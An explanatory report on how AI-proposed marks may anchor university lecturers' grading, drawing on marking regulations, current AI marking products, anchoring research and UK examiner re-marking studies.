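# Anchoring bias when lecturers see an AI-generated mark before making their own

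## What does a lecturer see when software proposes a mark?

People who see a number before estimating a price, a length or an exam mark tend to give an estimate closer to that number than they would have without it. Psychologists call this effect anchoring and the number the anchor.

Some marking software now uses artificial intelligence (AI) to propose a mark for a student's work and shows it to the lecturer before they have judged the work themselves. The lecturer can change the mark and is responsible for the final one, but they read the essay having already seen a number that can act as an anchor. Researchers have run few direct tests of this on university lecturers. Most of the evidence comes from schoolteachers, other professionals and laboratory volunteers, who differ from lecturers in what they judge and in the consequences of their judgements.

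### How a piece of university work gets its mark

Under the University of Westminster's *Handbook of Academic Regulations 2026* (2026), a marker assesses work against agreed criteria and uses academic judgement to decide on a number or grade. The London School of Economics' staff guidance, *Marking and moderation*, distinguishes mark schemes from marking criteria. A mark scheme allots marks to particular elements of an expected answer, such as the method and accuracy of a calculation, and suits quantitative courses. Marking criteria describe the knowledge and skills that an essay or report should show, and what each standard of achievement looks like. A rubric sets out such criteria in a grid, with a row for each criterion and a column for each level.

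An essay marker makes two decisions. *Principles of AI use in marking* (Williamson, 2026), a working paper for Ofqual, the regulator of school and vocational qualifications in England, describes them for exam marking. The marker first chooses the level whose description best fits the work, then chooses the exact mark within that level. The description gives little help with the second decision. It may be clear that an essay belongs in the 60s but unclear whether it deserves 62 or 66.

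UK universities mark most undergraduate work out of 100 and divide the scale into degree bands. *Your final degree classification* sets out the bands at the University of York: 70 and above is first class, 60 to 69 is upper second class (a "2:1"), 50 to 59 is lower second class (a "2:2"), 40 to 49 is third class, and anything below 40 is a fail. Master's-level modules have a pass mark of 50. The Quality Assurance Agency's *The Frameworks for Higher Education Qualifications of UK Degree-Awarding Bodies* (2024) describes each class of degree in words. A small change in a mark matters more when it crosses a boundary. Moving an essay from 58 to 61 raises it from a 2:2 to a 2:1, but moving it from 63 to 66 leaves it a 2:1.

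Universities differ in what happens after the first marker has marked a piece of work. In blind second marking, a second person marks the same work without seeing the first mark or comments, and the two markers then settle any difference. This is the default at LSE, while Westminster reserves it for work that weighs heavily in the degree, such as a dissertation worth 40 credits or more, and for courses whose professional body requires it. In open second marking, the second marker sees the first mark and comments and decides whether they are right. LSE warns that the first marker's verdict may influence the second marker, and that differences in seniority may affect the outcome. Blind marking takes more time, however, and LSE also warns that the two markers may split the difference, which draws marks towards the middle of the range.

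Universities also need a discrepancy threshold, the gap between two marks above which someone must discuss the work or mark it again. Under London Metropolitan University's *Marking and Moderation Policy* (2025), the first mark stands if the two marks are less than 5% apart; markers discuss larger differences, and a third marker steps in if they cannot agree.

Moderation is a lighter check, in which a moderator looks at a sample of marks already given to see whether they are justified and consistent. At Westminster, the sample for a module with fewer than 100 students must cover at least 20% of them or ten students, whichever is greater; for a module with more than 300, 10% is enough. The moderator does not award marks. In one case in Durham University's *Moderation Examples*, a moderator would have marked several essays differently but leaves the first marker's marks unchanged because they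 are fully justifiable. This rule is sensible when two humans differ by a few marks, but it makes moderation a poor way to detect anchoring. If an AI mark led a first marker to give 61 instead of 64, a moderator would probably find 61 justifiable too.

### How a language model produces a mark

When software proposes a mark, the lecturer sees a number, a score for each criterion and a rationale in fluent academic prose, much as a colleague might provide. The instructions can also resemble those given to a colleague. When Smith, Shore and Francis had ChatGPT mark 50 undergraduate bioscience essays, they gave it seven assessment criteria, much as a department would give them to a new marker. The resemblance is no guide to accuracy, since the *OpRaise Report* put agreement between AI systems and human markers on the degree band at only 35% to 65%. The lecturer also does not see how the mark was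 produced. A large language model is a program that has learned from large quantities of text to predict the next word or word fragment. The software gives it the student's script, the rubric and an instruction to mark as a single text, sometimes with a few marked examples, and the model continues that text piece by piece until it has produced scores, comments and a total. Williamson explains that the rubric shapes this continuation but does not become part of the model, so the same script can receive different marks on two occasions, even at the settings that should keep variation lowest, and replacing a word with a synonym can alter a model's performance. The model generates its written reasons by the same process, and Williamson cites research showing that they need not reflect how it reached its answer.

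### One essay, three workflows

Suppose a lecturer would give a second-year essay 64 if they saw no other mark. The AI mark is 58, on the other side of the 2:1 boundary.

In an AI-first workflow, the lecturer sees the AI mark before forming or recording her own. She opens the essay and finds a mark of 58 beside it, with criterion scores and comments. She reads the essay, perhaps looking first for the weaknesses mentioned in the comments, then edits or keeps the mark and approves the result. Suppose she records 60 but would have given 64 without seeing the AI mark. The university has a record of the 58 and the 60 but not the 64, because she never wrote it down and may never have arrived at it.

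In the mark-first workflow, the lecturer reads the essay and records a provisional mark of 64, meaning one entered before she has seen anyone else's. The software then shows its mark of 58 and its reasons. She can reread the passages those reasons refer to and keep her mark or revise it, for instance to 62. The AI mark can still influence her, but the record holds 64, 58 and 62, so anyone can see how much she changed her mark.

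In parallel blind marking, the lecturer marks the essay without seeing the software's mark, and the software produces its mark without using the lecturer's. If the lecturer gives 64, the software produces 58, and the department's discrepancy threshold is five marks, the essay goes to a second lecturer or to a discussion. If the software had produced 61, the lecturer's 64 would have stood, and she would never have needed to see the software's mark. This procedure protects only the first marker from anchoring. A reviewer who receives the essay with both marks attached has two anchors, unless the department hides them until the reviewer has marked it too.

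Williamson compares several arrangements of this sort for school qualifications. If an AI system marks everything and a human reviews every response, she expects anchoring, uncritical review, or both. If the two mark in parallel and large gaps trigger a review, she expects the design to avoid anchoring. These judgements concern exam marking and are based on principle, not on experiments with lecturers. She also lists full human review of AI marks as bringing no gain in efficiency. If lecturers who see the AI mark first still read each essay as closely as before, most of the work remains, and the large savings come from reading less.

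English schools already use a version of the comparison step. No More Marking's *Solving GCSE mocks* describes its use on practice papers for the exams that pupils take at 16. The company adjusted its AI scores to fit the teachers' marks overall, then flagged cases where an individual teacher's marks were far from the AI scores. A senior marker reviewed those cases and made the final decision.

### What current products put on the screen

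Canvas is a platform through which students submit work and lecturers return it, and SpeedGrader is its marking screen. Its maker released an AI marking feature there for general use on 18 April 2026, switched off by default, as Instructure (2026) announced. The sequence in Instructure's *How do I use the IgniteAI Grading Assistance for SpeedGrader* is short:

1. The lecturer opens a submission and clicks a button labelled "Auto-Evaluate".
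2. The software fills in a rating and a comment for every criterion in the rubric.
3. The lecturer changes whatever she disagrees with, or clears the whole evaluation and runs it again.
4. She submits the assessment, and the student sees a label saying that the evaluation was AI-assisted.

Instructure tells lecturers that they must review and approve every score and comment before submitting. It also says that, among other limits, the software does not check whether factual claims are true or cited sources are credible. This is an AI-first workflow, which Instructure's *Speed meets substance* aptly calls "draft-first grading". The suggested ratings appear only after the lecturer clicks, so a disciplined lecturer could read the essay and write down her own mark first, but the guide does not include that step.

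Inspera Graide cannot suggest marks until a human has marked some scripts. It uses classification AI, which sorts answers into categories learned from marked examples. Its maker, Inspera, distinguishes this from the generative AI behind ChatGPT. The lecturer marks the first scripts unaided, as few as five in some cases and typically 10 to 20 for essays. The software then proposes marks and feedback for the remaining submissions, and the lecturer must accept or reject each suggestion. In a batch of 200 essays, she might mark 20 with no AI mark in view, then see an AI mark before making her own on the other 180. For those 180, the anchor is based on human marking, quite possibly her own, which may make it both more accurate and harder to doubt. Inspera also retrains the model on suggestions that lecturers approve, so a mark accepted too readily can influence later suggestions.

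Some software assists with grading without proposing a mark. Gradescope's *AI-assisted grading and answer groups* describes software that sorts students' answers to multiple-choice and fill-in-the-blank questions into groups with the same content. The lecturer confirms or corrects each group, then applies the rubric once to the whole group. She could miss a wrong grouping and give a student the wrong mark, but she sees no AI mark that could influence her own. The feature works only for exams on a fixed PDF template, and essays are a harder case.

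Universities are also building their own tools. Jisc's *EduMark AI* (2025) describes one from London South Bank University. The tool's main workspace has one section for uploaded files and another for AI-generated or educator feedback. Jisc, which supports British colleges and universities with technology, was also piloting three commercial tools at the time, including Graide.

### Anchoring, automation bias and agreement

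In marking, anchoring occurs when seeing a number first shifts a lecturer's mark towards that number and away from the mark she would otherwise have given. This can happen even when she reads every page with care. Automation bias is accepting a machine's output, whether or not it is a number, with less scrutiny than the task calls for. A lecturer who passes on an AI comment praising an essay's evidence without checking whether the evidence is sound shows automation bias, even if she sets the mark entirely by herself. Times Higher Education's *Retaining human oversight of AI marking ‘complex’, trial finds* reported concern among university staff that oversight could shrink to a glance over the work and the AI feedback before a click on "next". Neither bias is present in plain agreement, where the lecturer checks the work properly and would have given the same mark anyway.

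Three lecturers could each receive the same essay with an AI mark of 58 and submit 58 for different reasons. The first would have given 61 on her own, but as she reads closely with 58 in front of her, the essay comes to look like a good 2:2, and she keeps the mark. The second skims two pages and accepts the mark. The third reads the whole essay and would have chosen 58 without the software. The marks file would show 58 each time, and the university would see a high rate of agreement between lecturers and software whichever of these behaviours was common.

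An AI-first workflow does not normally produce the information needed to tell anchoring from automation bias. Detecting anchoring requires knowing what the first lecturer would have given without the AI mark, either from a provisional mark or from comparable lecturers who never saw the AI's. For the second lecturer, the time she spent on the essay would be a clue, though some people read both quickly and well. The two biases can also occur together, since a lecturer who reads less has less of her own judgement to weigh against the AI mark.

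We also cannot tell from the definition of anchoring whether the first lecturer was wrong to end at 58. The AI comments may have shown her a real gap in the argument that she would otherwise have missed, in which case the lower mark could be the better one.

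## How does a number pull a judgement, and when is following it a mistake?

An AI mark of 58 probably carries some information about the essay beside it, but the best-known demonstration of anchoring used numbers unrelated to the question. In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported an experiment in which they spun a wheel of fortune in front of volunteers. The volunteers said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% in the group that saw 10 and 45% in the group that saw 65. Payments for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

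Schley and Weingarten, in *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, pooled 2,601 results from the research that followed. The average effect was about 0.8 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely judgements spread around their average), and it stayed large after they allowed for journals' preference for positive findings, so there is little doubt that anchoring happens. Psychologists still disagree about why, and their explanations have different implications for a lecturer who sees an AI mark first.

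### Four explanations, applied to one essay

Take again the lecturer who would give an essay 64 unaided and who sees an AI mark of 58.

The lecturer may adjust too little from the AI's mark. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) summarises this theory, which Epley and Gilovich developed from Tversky and Kahneman's original suggestion. The theory is that people start at the anchor, try values further and further from it, and stop at the first that seems plausible enough. Suppose the lecturer would find any mark from 60 to 68 defensible. If the AI's mark is 58, she rejects 58 and 59 and settles on 60. If it is 72, she stops at 68, even though her standards are the same, because she is working down instead of up.

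This explanation works less well when the anchor is plausible, as Strack and Mussweiler pointed out in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect* (1997). They cited an experiment in which suggested prices from $65,900 to $83,900 influenced estimates for a house listed at $74,900, although all of those prices were reasonable. Many AI marks will also be plausible. A lecturer who finds a mark of 58 defensible has no reason to adjust it, and the theory does not explain why she would end at 60 or 61.

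If anchoring happens because people stop adjusting too early, hurrying them should increase it. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, using four preregistered studies with 898 participants, and found no effect of time. In one study, 180 volunteers estimated the lengths of rivers. Their estimates averaged about 1,570 km longer with high anchors than with low ones, but volunteers with a two-minute limit were no more anchored than those with unlimited time. The limit roughly halved the time they took, but they did not report feeling more hurried, so this test may have been weak. Röseler and his co-authors reject the current version of the theory but still think some form of adjustment is the most promising explanation. Their result is a reason not to assume that giving lecturers more time per script would free them from the influence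 of an AI mark.

Strack and Mussweiler proposed selective search instead. To decide whether 58 is right, the lecturer imagines the essay as a 58 and looks for features that fit, such as a descriptive second section or thin referencing. When she then chooses a mark, those weaknesses come to mind more easily than the strengths. In one of their experiments, 32 German students judged whether a dimension of a landmark, such as the height of the Brandenburg Gate, was more or less than a given figure. When the students then estimated the same dimension, the high-anchor and low-anchor groups differed by 1.75 standard deviations. When they estimated a different dimension of the same building, such as its width, the difference was only 0.24. A bare number held in memory should have affected both estimates. In marking, a low AI score for referencing would therefore mainly affect the lecturer's own score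 for referencing.

Later tests have not supported this theory. In *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory*, Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019) repeated an experiment that the theory's supporters had treated as distinctive evidence of the process. None of their five experiments produced evidence for selective accessibility, although anchoring itself was very robust. Those experiments tested how people respond to a number. Marking software also supplies written comments, which could lead a lecturer to search selectively even if a number alone would not.

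Under Frederick and Mochon's theory of scale distortion, seeing a mark of 58 changes the lecturer's sense of the numbers but not her opinion of the essay. A mark of 64 now feels higher than it otherwise would, so she expresses the same opinion as 61. Her written feedback would still be what she would write for a 64.

Bahník (2021), in *Anchoring without scale distortion*, tested whether anchors work by changing how people use the response scale. The 512 participants, mostly students in Prague, compared 13 landmarks and other objects with 13 random numbers, then estimated the objects' sizes in metres. Twelve questions on the same scale separated each anchor from its estimate, which should have reset any distortion. Even so, estimates were about 234 metres higher with the highest possible anchor than with the lowest. Bahník allows that participants might have remembered the anchors or formed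 their estimates early, so the experiment does not rule out distortion. It does suggest that a lecturer who looks through a whole list of AI marks before she starts marking could still be anchored by each one when she reaches that essay.

The remaining explanation is that people treat the number as evidence. Grau and Bohner (2014), in *Anchoring Revisited*, describe a version based on the rules of conversation, in which volunteers assume that a cooperative experimenter would mention only numbers close to the truth. This assumption is often false in a laboratory, but it is sensible for lecturers to assume the same of an AI-generated mark, because the software has processed the essay and the university presumably chose that software for a reason.

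Belief in a number seems to add to its pull but not to be necessary for it. Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020), in *On the effect of anchoring on valuations*, asked people whether they would sell a bottle of wine at a plainly random price, and the price did not anchor their valuations, in a sample of 316. Bahník's participants, however, were strongly influenced by numbers they watched come up on a simulated slot machine. The results may differ because the first study asked people what wine was worth to them, while Bahník's asked them to guess the height of a tower. In Schley and Weingarten's pooled results, random numbers tended to produce smaller effects or none.

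All four explanations rest on experiments that usually ask, "Is it higher or lower than this?", which implies that the anchor is wrong. In Grau and Bohner's first study, 106 students gave 2,650 answers, and only three matched the anchor exactly. Marking software offers 58 as a mark that the lecturer can approve as it stands, so exact matches should be far more common. Grau and Bohner also found that the anchor affected the "higher or lower" answer itself. From unaided estimates, they expected about 16% of answers to fall beyond the more distant anchors, but 27% did. If lecturers behave similarly, asking them only whether an AI mark is too harsh or too generous would not prevent anchoring.

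### What makes the pull stronger or weaker

Published experiments differ in many ways at once, so comparing them is a poor way to find out which conditions matter. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preprint, instead varied the conditions within one preregistered project with 1,968 participants. The table gives its results beside the nearest equivalents in marking, which are analogies that the project did not test.

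| Condition | Effect on anchoring | Nearest equivalent in marking |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive load (other demands on attention) | Stronger | Marking while tired or interrupted |
| More extreme anchor | Stronger | An AI mark far from the lecturer's own view |
| Debiasing (measures meant to reduce anchoring) | Weaker | A prompt to consider why the AI mark may be wrong |
| Less diagnostic anchor (less informative about the answer) | Weaker | An AI mark from a tool known to be unreliable |
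| Greater subjective knowledge | Weaker | A lecturer who feels at home in the topic |
| Incentives | Small or none | A reward for accurate marking |
| Directional information | Small or none | Being told that the AI mark is too low |
| Precision of the anchor | Small or none | An AI mark of 58.5 instead of 58 |
| Page break between anchor and estimate | Small or none | An AI mark on the screen before the essay |

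The page-break result is the most relevant to design. It suggests that moving the AI mark to a separate screen would probably do little if the lecturer still passes through that screen on her way to the essay. Bahník's result with twelve intervening questions suggests the same. Having the lecturer mark the essay before she sees the AI mark is different, because she has no anchor to remember when she first judges it.

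Larger shifts towards extreme anchors do not necessarily mean that lecturers are more susceptible to them. If lecturers always moved 40% of the way towards the AI mark, an AI mark 20 marks away would shift them by eight marks, and one five marks away would shift them by two.

Some of these results conflict with other work. Schley and Weingarten found smaller effects in experiments that offered incentives or told people which direction to adjust, while the metastudy found that neither made much difference. *50 Years of Anchoring*, an earlier preprint that reported the pooled literature and the metastudy together, found that the two agreed on extremity, cognitive load, knowledge and debiasing but not on incentives. The evidence on cognitive load is also mixed, because Röseler (2024) reported three replications with 657 participants in which neither load nor a warning about anchoring made a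 difference. The metastudy is larger, but it would still be premature to claim that tired lecturers are more easily anchored.

The metastudy's pattern best fits two explanations: adjustment from the anchor, and noise, meaning uncertainty about the right value. It fits less well with selective search or with the idea that people form a favourable attitude to the anchor. *Noise Increases Anchoring Effects* argues that a bias towards the anchor has to exist, but that the range of values a person finds plausible determines how far the anchor can move their judgement. In 11 preregistered experiments with 3,552 adults, anchoring was stronger for larger quantities, such as more dots in a picture, because they are harder to judge exactly.

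On the noise account, an AI mark of 58 can shift a lecturer's mark slightly if she thinks that only 63, 64 and 65 are defensible, but much further if she would defend anything from 58 to 70. The account therefore predicts more anchoring on essays, where the criteria leave the exact mark open, than on calculations with a detailed mark scheme. None of the experiments described so far used lecturers or student work.

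### Two measures of the pull

Weight of advice is the share of the distance from a person's own first estimate to the advice that the person then moves:

weight of advice = (final mark − own mark) / (AI mark − own mark)

Suppose a lecturer in a mark-first workflow records 68, sees an AI mark of 58 and settles on 64. She has moved four marks of the ten-mark gap, so her weight of advice is 0.4. A lecturer who ignores the AI mark scores 0, and one who adopts it scores 1. The measure is unstable when the two marks are close. If she records 60, the AI gives 59 and she changes to 59, she scores 1 for moving a single mark. If the two marks are the same, the measure is undefined because calculating it would mean dividing by zero.

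Nobody can compute this in an AI-first workflow, because the lecturer doesn't record a mark of her own before seeing the AI's. Asking her afterwards what she would have given doesn't solve the problem, since she already has 58 in mind when she answers. A colleague's blind mark can't replace hers either, because two lecturers often disagree about an essay, and the calculation would count their disagreement as movement towards or away from the AI mark. Recording a provisional mark may itself change how far lecturers move, which is a question for experiments on the order of advice.

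The anchoring index avoids the problem by comparing groups. Researchers take one script, show it to some lecturers beside a low AI mark and to others beside a high one, and allocate the lecturers at random:

anchoring index = (average beside high anchor − average beside low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

If lecturers give a script an average of 61 when they see an AI mark of 55, and 67 when they see one of 70, the index is 6/15, or 0.4. An index of 0 means that the AI mark made no difference, and an index of 1 means that the averages moved as far apart as the anchors. A third group that sees no AI mark shows how far each anchor pulled the marks. If that group averages 65, the low anchor pulled marks down by four and the high anchor pulled them up by two. At least one of the two AI marks has to be made up, so a department should run this test only on scripts whose real marks are already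 final.

On this scale, Tversky and Kahneman's wheel experiment has an index of about 0.36, because the anchors were 55 points apart and the median estimates were 20 points apart. *Anchoring effect*, by Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, describes an experiment in which judges considered a prosecutor's demand of either 34 or 12 months in prison for the same crime. Their sentences differed by almost eight months, which also gives an index of about 0.36, although the judges knew that the demand came from a computer science student playing the prosecutor. Judges are trained and experienced in sentencing, so they are closer to lecturers than most laboratory volunteers are, but sentencing a described case is still very different from marking an essay.

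The index describes a group, and universities should not use scores of this kind to pick out susceptible lecturers. In *Testing the Reliability of Anchoring Susceptibility Scores*, Weber and Röseler calculated four kinds of individual score for 78 people. The group showed anchoring, but the reliability of every score was very low or zero, so the scores were almost useless for measuring any stable susceptibility in a person. In *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, Röseler, Weber and colleagues reached the same conclusion from more than 50,000 anchored estimates.

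### When moving towards the AI mark is reasonable

Neither measure distinguishes bias from good judgement. A number from a wheel of fortune contains no information about the right answer, so any movement towards it is a mistake. An AI mark usually contains some information, which a lecturer who never moved towards it would be ignoring, but it is hard to know how far to move.

Statistics gives an exact answer under simple assumptions. Suppose that each essay has a right mark, for instance the average that a large panel of careful markers would give. The lecturer's marks miss it by a typical amount σh and the software's by σa (both are standard deviations). Suppose also that neither is too harsh or too generous on average, and that the lecturer's error on an essay says nothing about the software's error on it. If the final mark puts weight w on the AI mark and 1 − w on the lecturer's, the variance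 of its error, which is the square of its typical size, is

(1 − w)²σh² + w²σa²

This is smallest when

w = σh² / (σh² + σa²)

If a lecturer's typical error is 5 marks and the AI's is 8 (illustrative figures), w is 25/(25 + 64), or about 0.28, so the AI mark gets some weight even though it is less accurate. The lecturer who recorded 68 and saw 58 should move to about 65. Her typical error then falls from 5 marks to about 4.2, because the two sets of errors partly cancel.

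Her move to 64 gave the AI mark a weight of 0.4, which was too large by this standard. At that weight, her typical error would be 4.4, which is still lower than if she marked alone. She would do worse than marking alone only if the weight were above about 0.56, and if she adopted the AI mark outright, her typical error would be 8. A lecturer can therefore give an AI mark too much weight and still mark more accurately than if she had not seen it.

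However, if the software's marks are four too low on average, giving them a weight of 0.28 lowers final marks by about one on average, unless someone corrects the AI marks first. The benefit also shrinks if the lecturer and the software tend to make the same mistakes. A department can estimate how large the lecturer's and the software's errors are only by comparing both sets of marks with a better standard, such as the average mark from several blind markers.

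A lecturer in an AI-first workflow has a more basic problem, even if she knows the formula and both error sizes. The formula combines the AI mark with one made independently of it, and she has no independent mark. Suppose she would have given the essay 68 unaided, but after seeing the AI's 58 she thinks it is worth 64. She takes 64 for her own opinion, gives the AI mark its weight of 0.28, and moves to about 62. She has now counted the AI mark twice, the first time without noticing. Its total weight is about 0.57, and her typical error is slightly larger than if she had never seen it. She cannot correct for the first pull because she does not know she would have given 68.

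## Do markers anchor on marks given by other people?

Long before AI marking, universities and exam boards asked second markers to mark scripts that already had a mark on them. Researchers studied how that first mark influenced second markers by showing it to some and hiding it from others. Most of these studies used examiners of school qualifications in England, who usually work to more detailed mark schemes than lecturers do.

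### Moderators of politics exams

The study closest to university marking is *Are Moderators Moderate?* (Garry, McCool and O'Neill, 2005), which concerns politics exams. The researchers predicted that moderators would anchor on the first marker's grade. If so, moderators should change that grade by less than the difference between the grades of two markers who can't see each other's. Their experiment confirmed the prediction. They concluded that double-blind marking is more objective and reliable than moderation, but costs more to administer.

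The paper's abstract gives the direction of the result but not the number of scripts or markers, or the size of either gap. It therefore supports the claim that moderators stay close to the first mark but gives no estimate of how far a lecturer's mark might move. It also omits the moderators' instructions, which matter for interpreting the result.

### Re-marking with the first marks removed

Exam boards have published figures for the size of this effect. Murphy (1979), in *Removing the marks from examination scripts before remarking them*, had two senior examiners re-mark photocopies of the same 200 scripts. The original examiner's marks and comments were visible on 100 of them and had been removed from the rest. The abstract reports only that removal made a considerable difference, but Ofqual's *Research into alternative marking review processes for exams* (2015) gives the figures, shown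 in the table below. The two conditions used different scripts, however, so the 100 with visible marks might have been easier to agree about.

Vidal Rodeiro (2007), in *Agreement between outcomes from different double marking models*, took 200 scripts in Classical Greek and 200 in English from the exams that pupils take at 16. In each subject, two senior or experienced examiners each marked 100 scripts with the original marks and comments visible and another 100 without them, so every script was marked both ways. Two assistant examiners also marked 100 scripts each without the original marks and comments.

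The table compares the second marks with the original ones. For Vidal Rodeiro's study, it includes only the senior or experienced examiners. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of marks rose and fell exactly together.

| Study | Average gap, first mark hidden | Average gap, first mark visible | Correlation, hidden | Correlation, visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murphy, essay scripts | 5.51 | 2.74 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
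| Vidal Rodeiro, Classical Greek (out of 60) | 1.97 | 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Vidal Rodeiro, English (out of 40) | 5.64 | 1.84 | 0.66 | 0.93 |

Seeing the first mark halved the gap in Murphy's study and cut it by about two thirds in both of Vidal Rodeiro's subjects, although the English examiners disagreed far more to begin with. In English, the second mark matched the first exactly on 3% of scripts when the first was hidden and on 36% when it was visible.

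These reductions correspond roughly to weights of advice of a half and two thirds, though the comparison is loose because no examiner recorded a mark of their own before seeing the first one. If two markers are equally accurate, the formula for combining marks gives each a weight of a half, so moving halfway towards a colleague's mark can be sensible when the second marker is setting the final mark. It is less sensible when the department wants the second mark as a check on the first, because the more the second mark depends on the first, the less useful it is as a check.

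In English, the original examiners gave an average of 22.1 marks out of 40. The two senior examiners gave the same scripts an average of 25.3 when they could not see the original marks and 22.7 when they could. The gap between their average and the original examiners' average therefore fell from 3.2 marks to 0.6.

The examiners do not seem to have saved time by relying on the earlier marks. They marked five or six scripts an hour in both conditions, although some had expected the annotated scripts to go faster. Speed is a crude measure of care, but this result fits anchoring better than automation bias.

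A visible first mark also makes a discrepancy threshold much less useful. Vidal Rodeiro sent a script to the principal examiner when two marks differed by more than 10% of the available marks. In English, 103 of 200 scripts went to the principal examiner when senior examiners re-marked them without seeing the first mark, but only 23 did when the first mark was visible. In Classical Greek, the numbers were five and none. A department that combined open second marking with a threshold could therefore find few large differences and wrongly conclude that its markers agreed about the work.

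Ofqual describes a study by Billington (2012) in which senior examiners checked assistant examiners' marking with the assistants' marks in view. This appeared to overestimate the assistants' accuracy, compared with having the assistants mark clean scripts for which marks had already been agreed. The exam board AQA (2009) reported a similar pattern from earlier trials.

### What the comments add

Murphy and Vidal Rodeiro left both marks and comments on the scripts in the visible condition, so neither study shows how much of the effect came from the marks alone. However, marks with comments are closer to what marking software produces than the bare numbers used in laboratory experiments.

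Vidal Rodeiro suggests that comments direct the second examiner's attention. A note in the margin may point out something the second examiner would have missed, but if the first examiner overlooked something important, the second becomes more likely to overlook it too. Vidal Rodeiro takes this argument from Wilmut (1984), a pilot study that removed some or all of the marks and comments from scripts before re-marking. Partial removal could separate the effect of comments from that of marks, but Vidal Rodeiro reports no figures from the study.

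She offers two explanations for her results. Examiners may be unable to ignore an earlier judgement, or they may see from the comments why the first examiner gave that mark and be happy to agree. *An exploratory investigation into how moderators of non-examined assessments make their judgements* (Cuff, 2017), which draws on interviews with ten moderators of school coursework, provides some support for the second explanation. Some moderators said that teachers' annotations pointed out things they might otherwise have missed.

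Another possible explanation for the drop in generosity in English is that the senior examiners treated the original marks as a guide to the standard in force. A change in the average across 200 scripts is hard to explain by features that examiners noticed in individual essays. Using the marks as a guide would have been reasonable, since the study did not include the full standardisation meeting that examiners normally attend. A lecturer who marks a batch of essays with AI marks beside them could pick up the software's standard in the same way. If the software is harsh, she may become harsher on every essay, including those where she disagrees with its comments.

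### Is a moderator supposed to defer?

A moderator who leaves a mark unchanged may not have moved her own judgement towards it. Under rules like Durham's, she can approve a 61 as justifiable while still thinking the script deserves 64, and the record then shows no difference between her and the first marker. A group of moderators who did this would produce the result that Garry and colleagues found, even if none of them had been anchored.

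The objection also applies to reviews of school exam results. When a candidate challenges a mark, the reviewer should change it only if the original cannot be justified. Moderators of school coursework are in a similar position. Cuff explains that they aim to align standards between schools, not to re-mark individual pieces, so the school's marks stand if the moderator's marks are within a set tolerance of them.

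This objection is much weaker against Murphy and Vidal Rodeiro, whose examiners were re-marking scripts. Vidal Rodeiro told hers to follow the same marking instructions as the original examiners. However, everyone who saw earlier marks in these two studies was a senior or experienced examiner. Some may have been used to checking other people's marks and may have brought that habit to the studies.

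*An Investigation of Targeted Double Marking for GCSE and GCE* (Fearnley, 2005) is the study least open to the objection. Assistant examiners in English and business studies marked the same 100 scripts in their subject. Sixteen in each subject marked clean copies. Others worked in pairs. The first examiner marked and annotated the scripts, and the second then marked them with those marks and annotations visible. The second examiner was doing an ordinary marking job and had no reason to defer to the first, who was a colleague of the same rank.

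The second examiners still gave marks close to the first examiners'. Average marks differed significantly in 10 of the 16 pairs who marked independently, but in only 3 of the 15 pairs where the second examiner could see the first one's marks. Fearnley had tried to match severe examiners with lenient ones in those 15 pairs, which should have made differences more common.

He also tested whether averaging a pair's marks brought them closer to those of a senior examiner who had marked clean scripts. The fairest comparison uses pairs matched in the same way in both conditions. In English, averaging reduced the typical distance from the senior examiner by 0.6 marks out of 54 when the pair had marked independently, and by 0.4 when the second examiner had seen the first's marks. In business studies, the reductions were about 0.6 and zero. The business studies result is harder to interpret because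 examiners in the annotated group gave, on average, over five marks more than the senior examiner, and averaging does not correct generosity that both examiners share.

Averaging two marks reduces error less when one marker has seen the other's mark. Suppose two markers are equally accurate and make unrelated errors. If they mark independently, averaging cuts the typical error by about 29%. If the second marker sees the first mark and moves two thirds of the way towards it, as Vidal Rodeiro's figures suggest, the first marker's judgement gets five sixths of the weight in the average, and the typical error falls by only about 15%.

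In Fearnley's study, one senior English examiner marked scripts that already carried marks from two assistants. One assistant's marks had an average correlation of only 0.69 with the other examiners' marks, but 0.92 with his. The senior examiner's average mark was also lower than that of the other senior examiner, who had marked clean copies, and closer to the two assistants' low averages. He was only one person, though, and may have been a severe marker anyway.

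Seeing a mark may change how moderators read the work, even when they have good reason to leave the mark alone. Cuff's ten moderators formed expectations from the school's marks before they read the work, and seven sorted the scripts by mark first. One said of very low-scoring work that "invariably the marker is right". Cuff warns that such practices may make agreement with the original marks more likely, although interviews cannot show by how much.

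In practice, reviewers do not always defer to the original mark either. When Ofqual surveyed examiners, some said they reviewed the original marking, while others said they partly re-marked the script. In 2014, more than 80% of the mark changes after challenges to school exam results were within the original marking tolerance, which suggests many reviewers replaced one defensible mark with another.

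Deference also may not serve the purpose of moderation. Sadler writes in *Assuring academic achievement standards* that moderation should make a student's mark independent of who marks the work. If a moderator would approve either 61 or 64, the mark still depends on who marked the work first. A department may accept this because it cannot afford to mark everything twice, but a moderator who approves a 61 would not necessarily have chosen that mark herself.

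The deference objection therefore weakens the politics study as evidence of anchoring, but it does not excuse a lecturer for deferring to an AI mark she sees first. If it is her job to decide the mark and she would have given 64, she does not have a reason to record the software's 58 just because it could be defended.

### Experience, and marks that move the other way

Expertise does not necessarily prevent anchoring in school grading, according to the summary of Dünnebier, Gräsel and Krolak-Schwerdt (2009) in *Two Studies, one Result* (Schmidt, Bohrer and Merk, 2022). The summary does not report whether experts were more or less affected than novices, and the examiner studies cannot settle that question either. They show that senior examiners stay close to a visible mark, but Vidal Rodeiro gave her assistant examiners only clean scripts, so the studies do not compare how more and less experienced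 people respond to the same marks.

A judgement can move towards a comparison, which psychologists call assimilation, or away from it, which they call contrast. Haar (2004) studied both effects in exam grading in *Assimilation and Contrast Effects in Sequential Judgments*, a doctoral thesis at Heidelberg. Haar and two friends had taken their oral finals one after another and could never decide whether the strongest of them should go first, to impress the examiners, or last, so that the others would not look worse by comparison.

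In three experiments by Haar, participants acted as teachers and graded two students, one after the other, from written or recorded exams. Haar varied whether the first student did well or badly, and used a seemingly unrelated task to get participants thinking about either similarities or differences. Those thinking about similarities tended to grade the second student closer to the first, while those thinking about differences tended to grade the second student further away. Across the three experiments, the shift toward the first student was stronger than the shift away.

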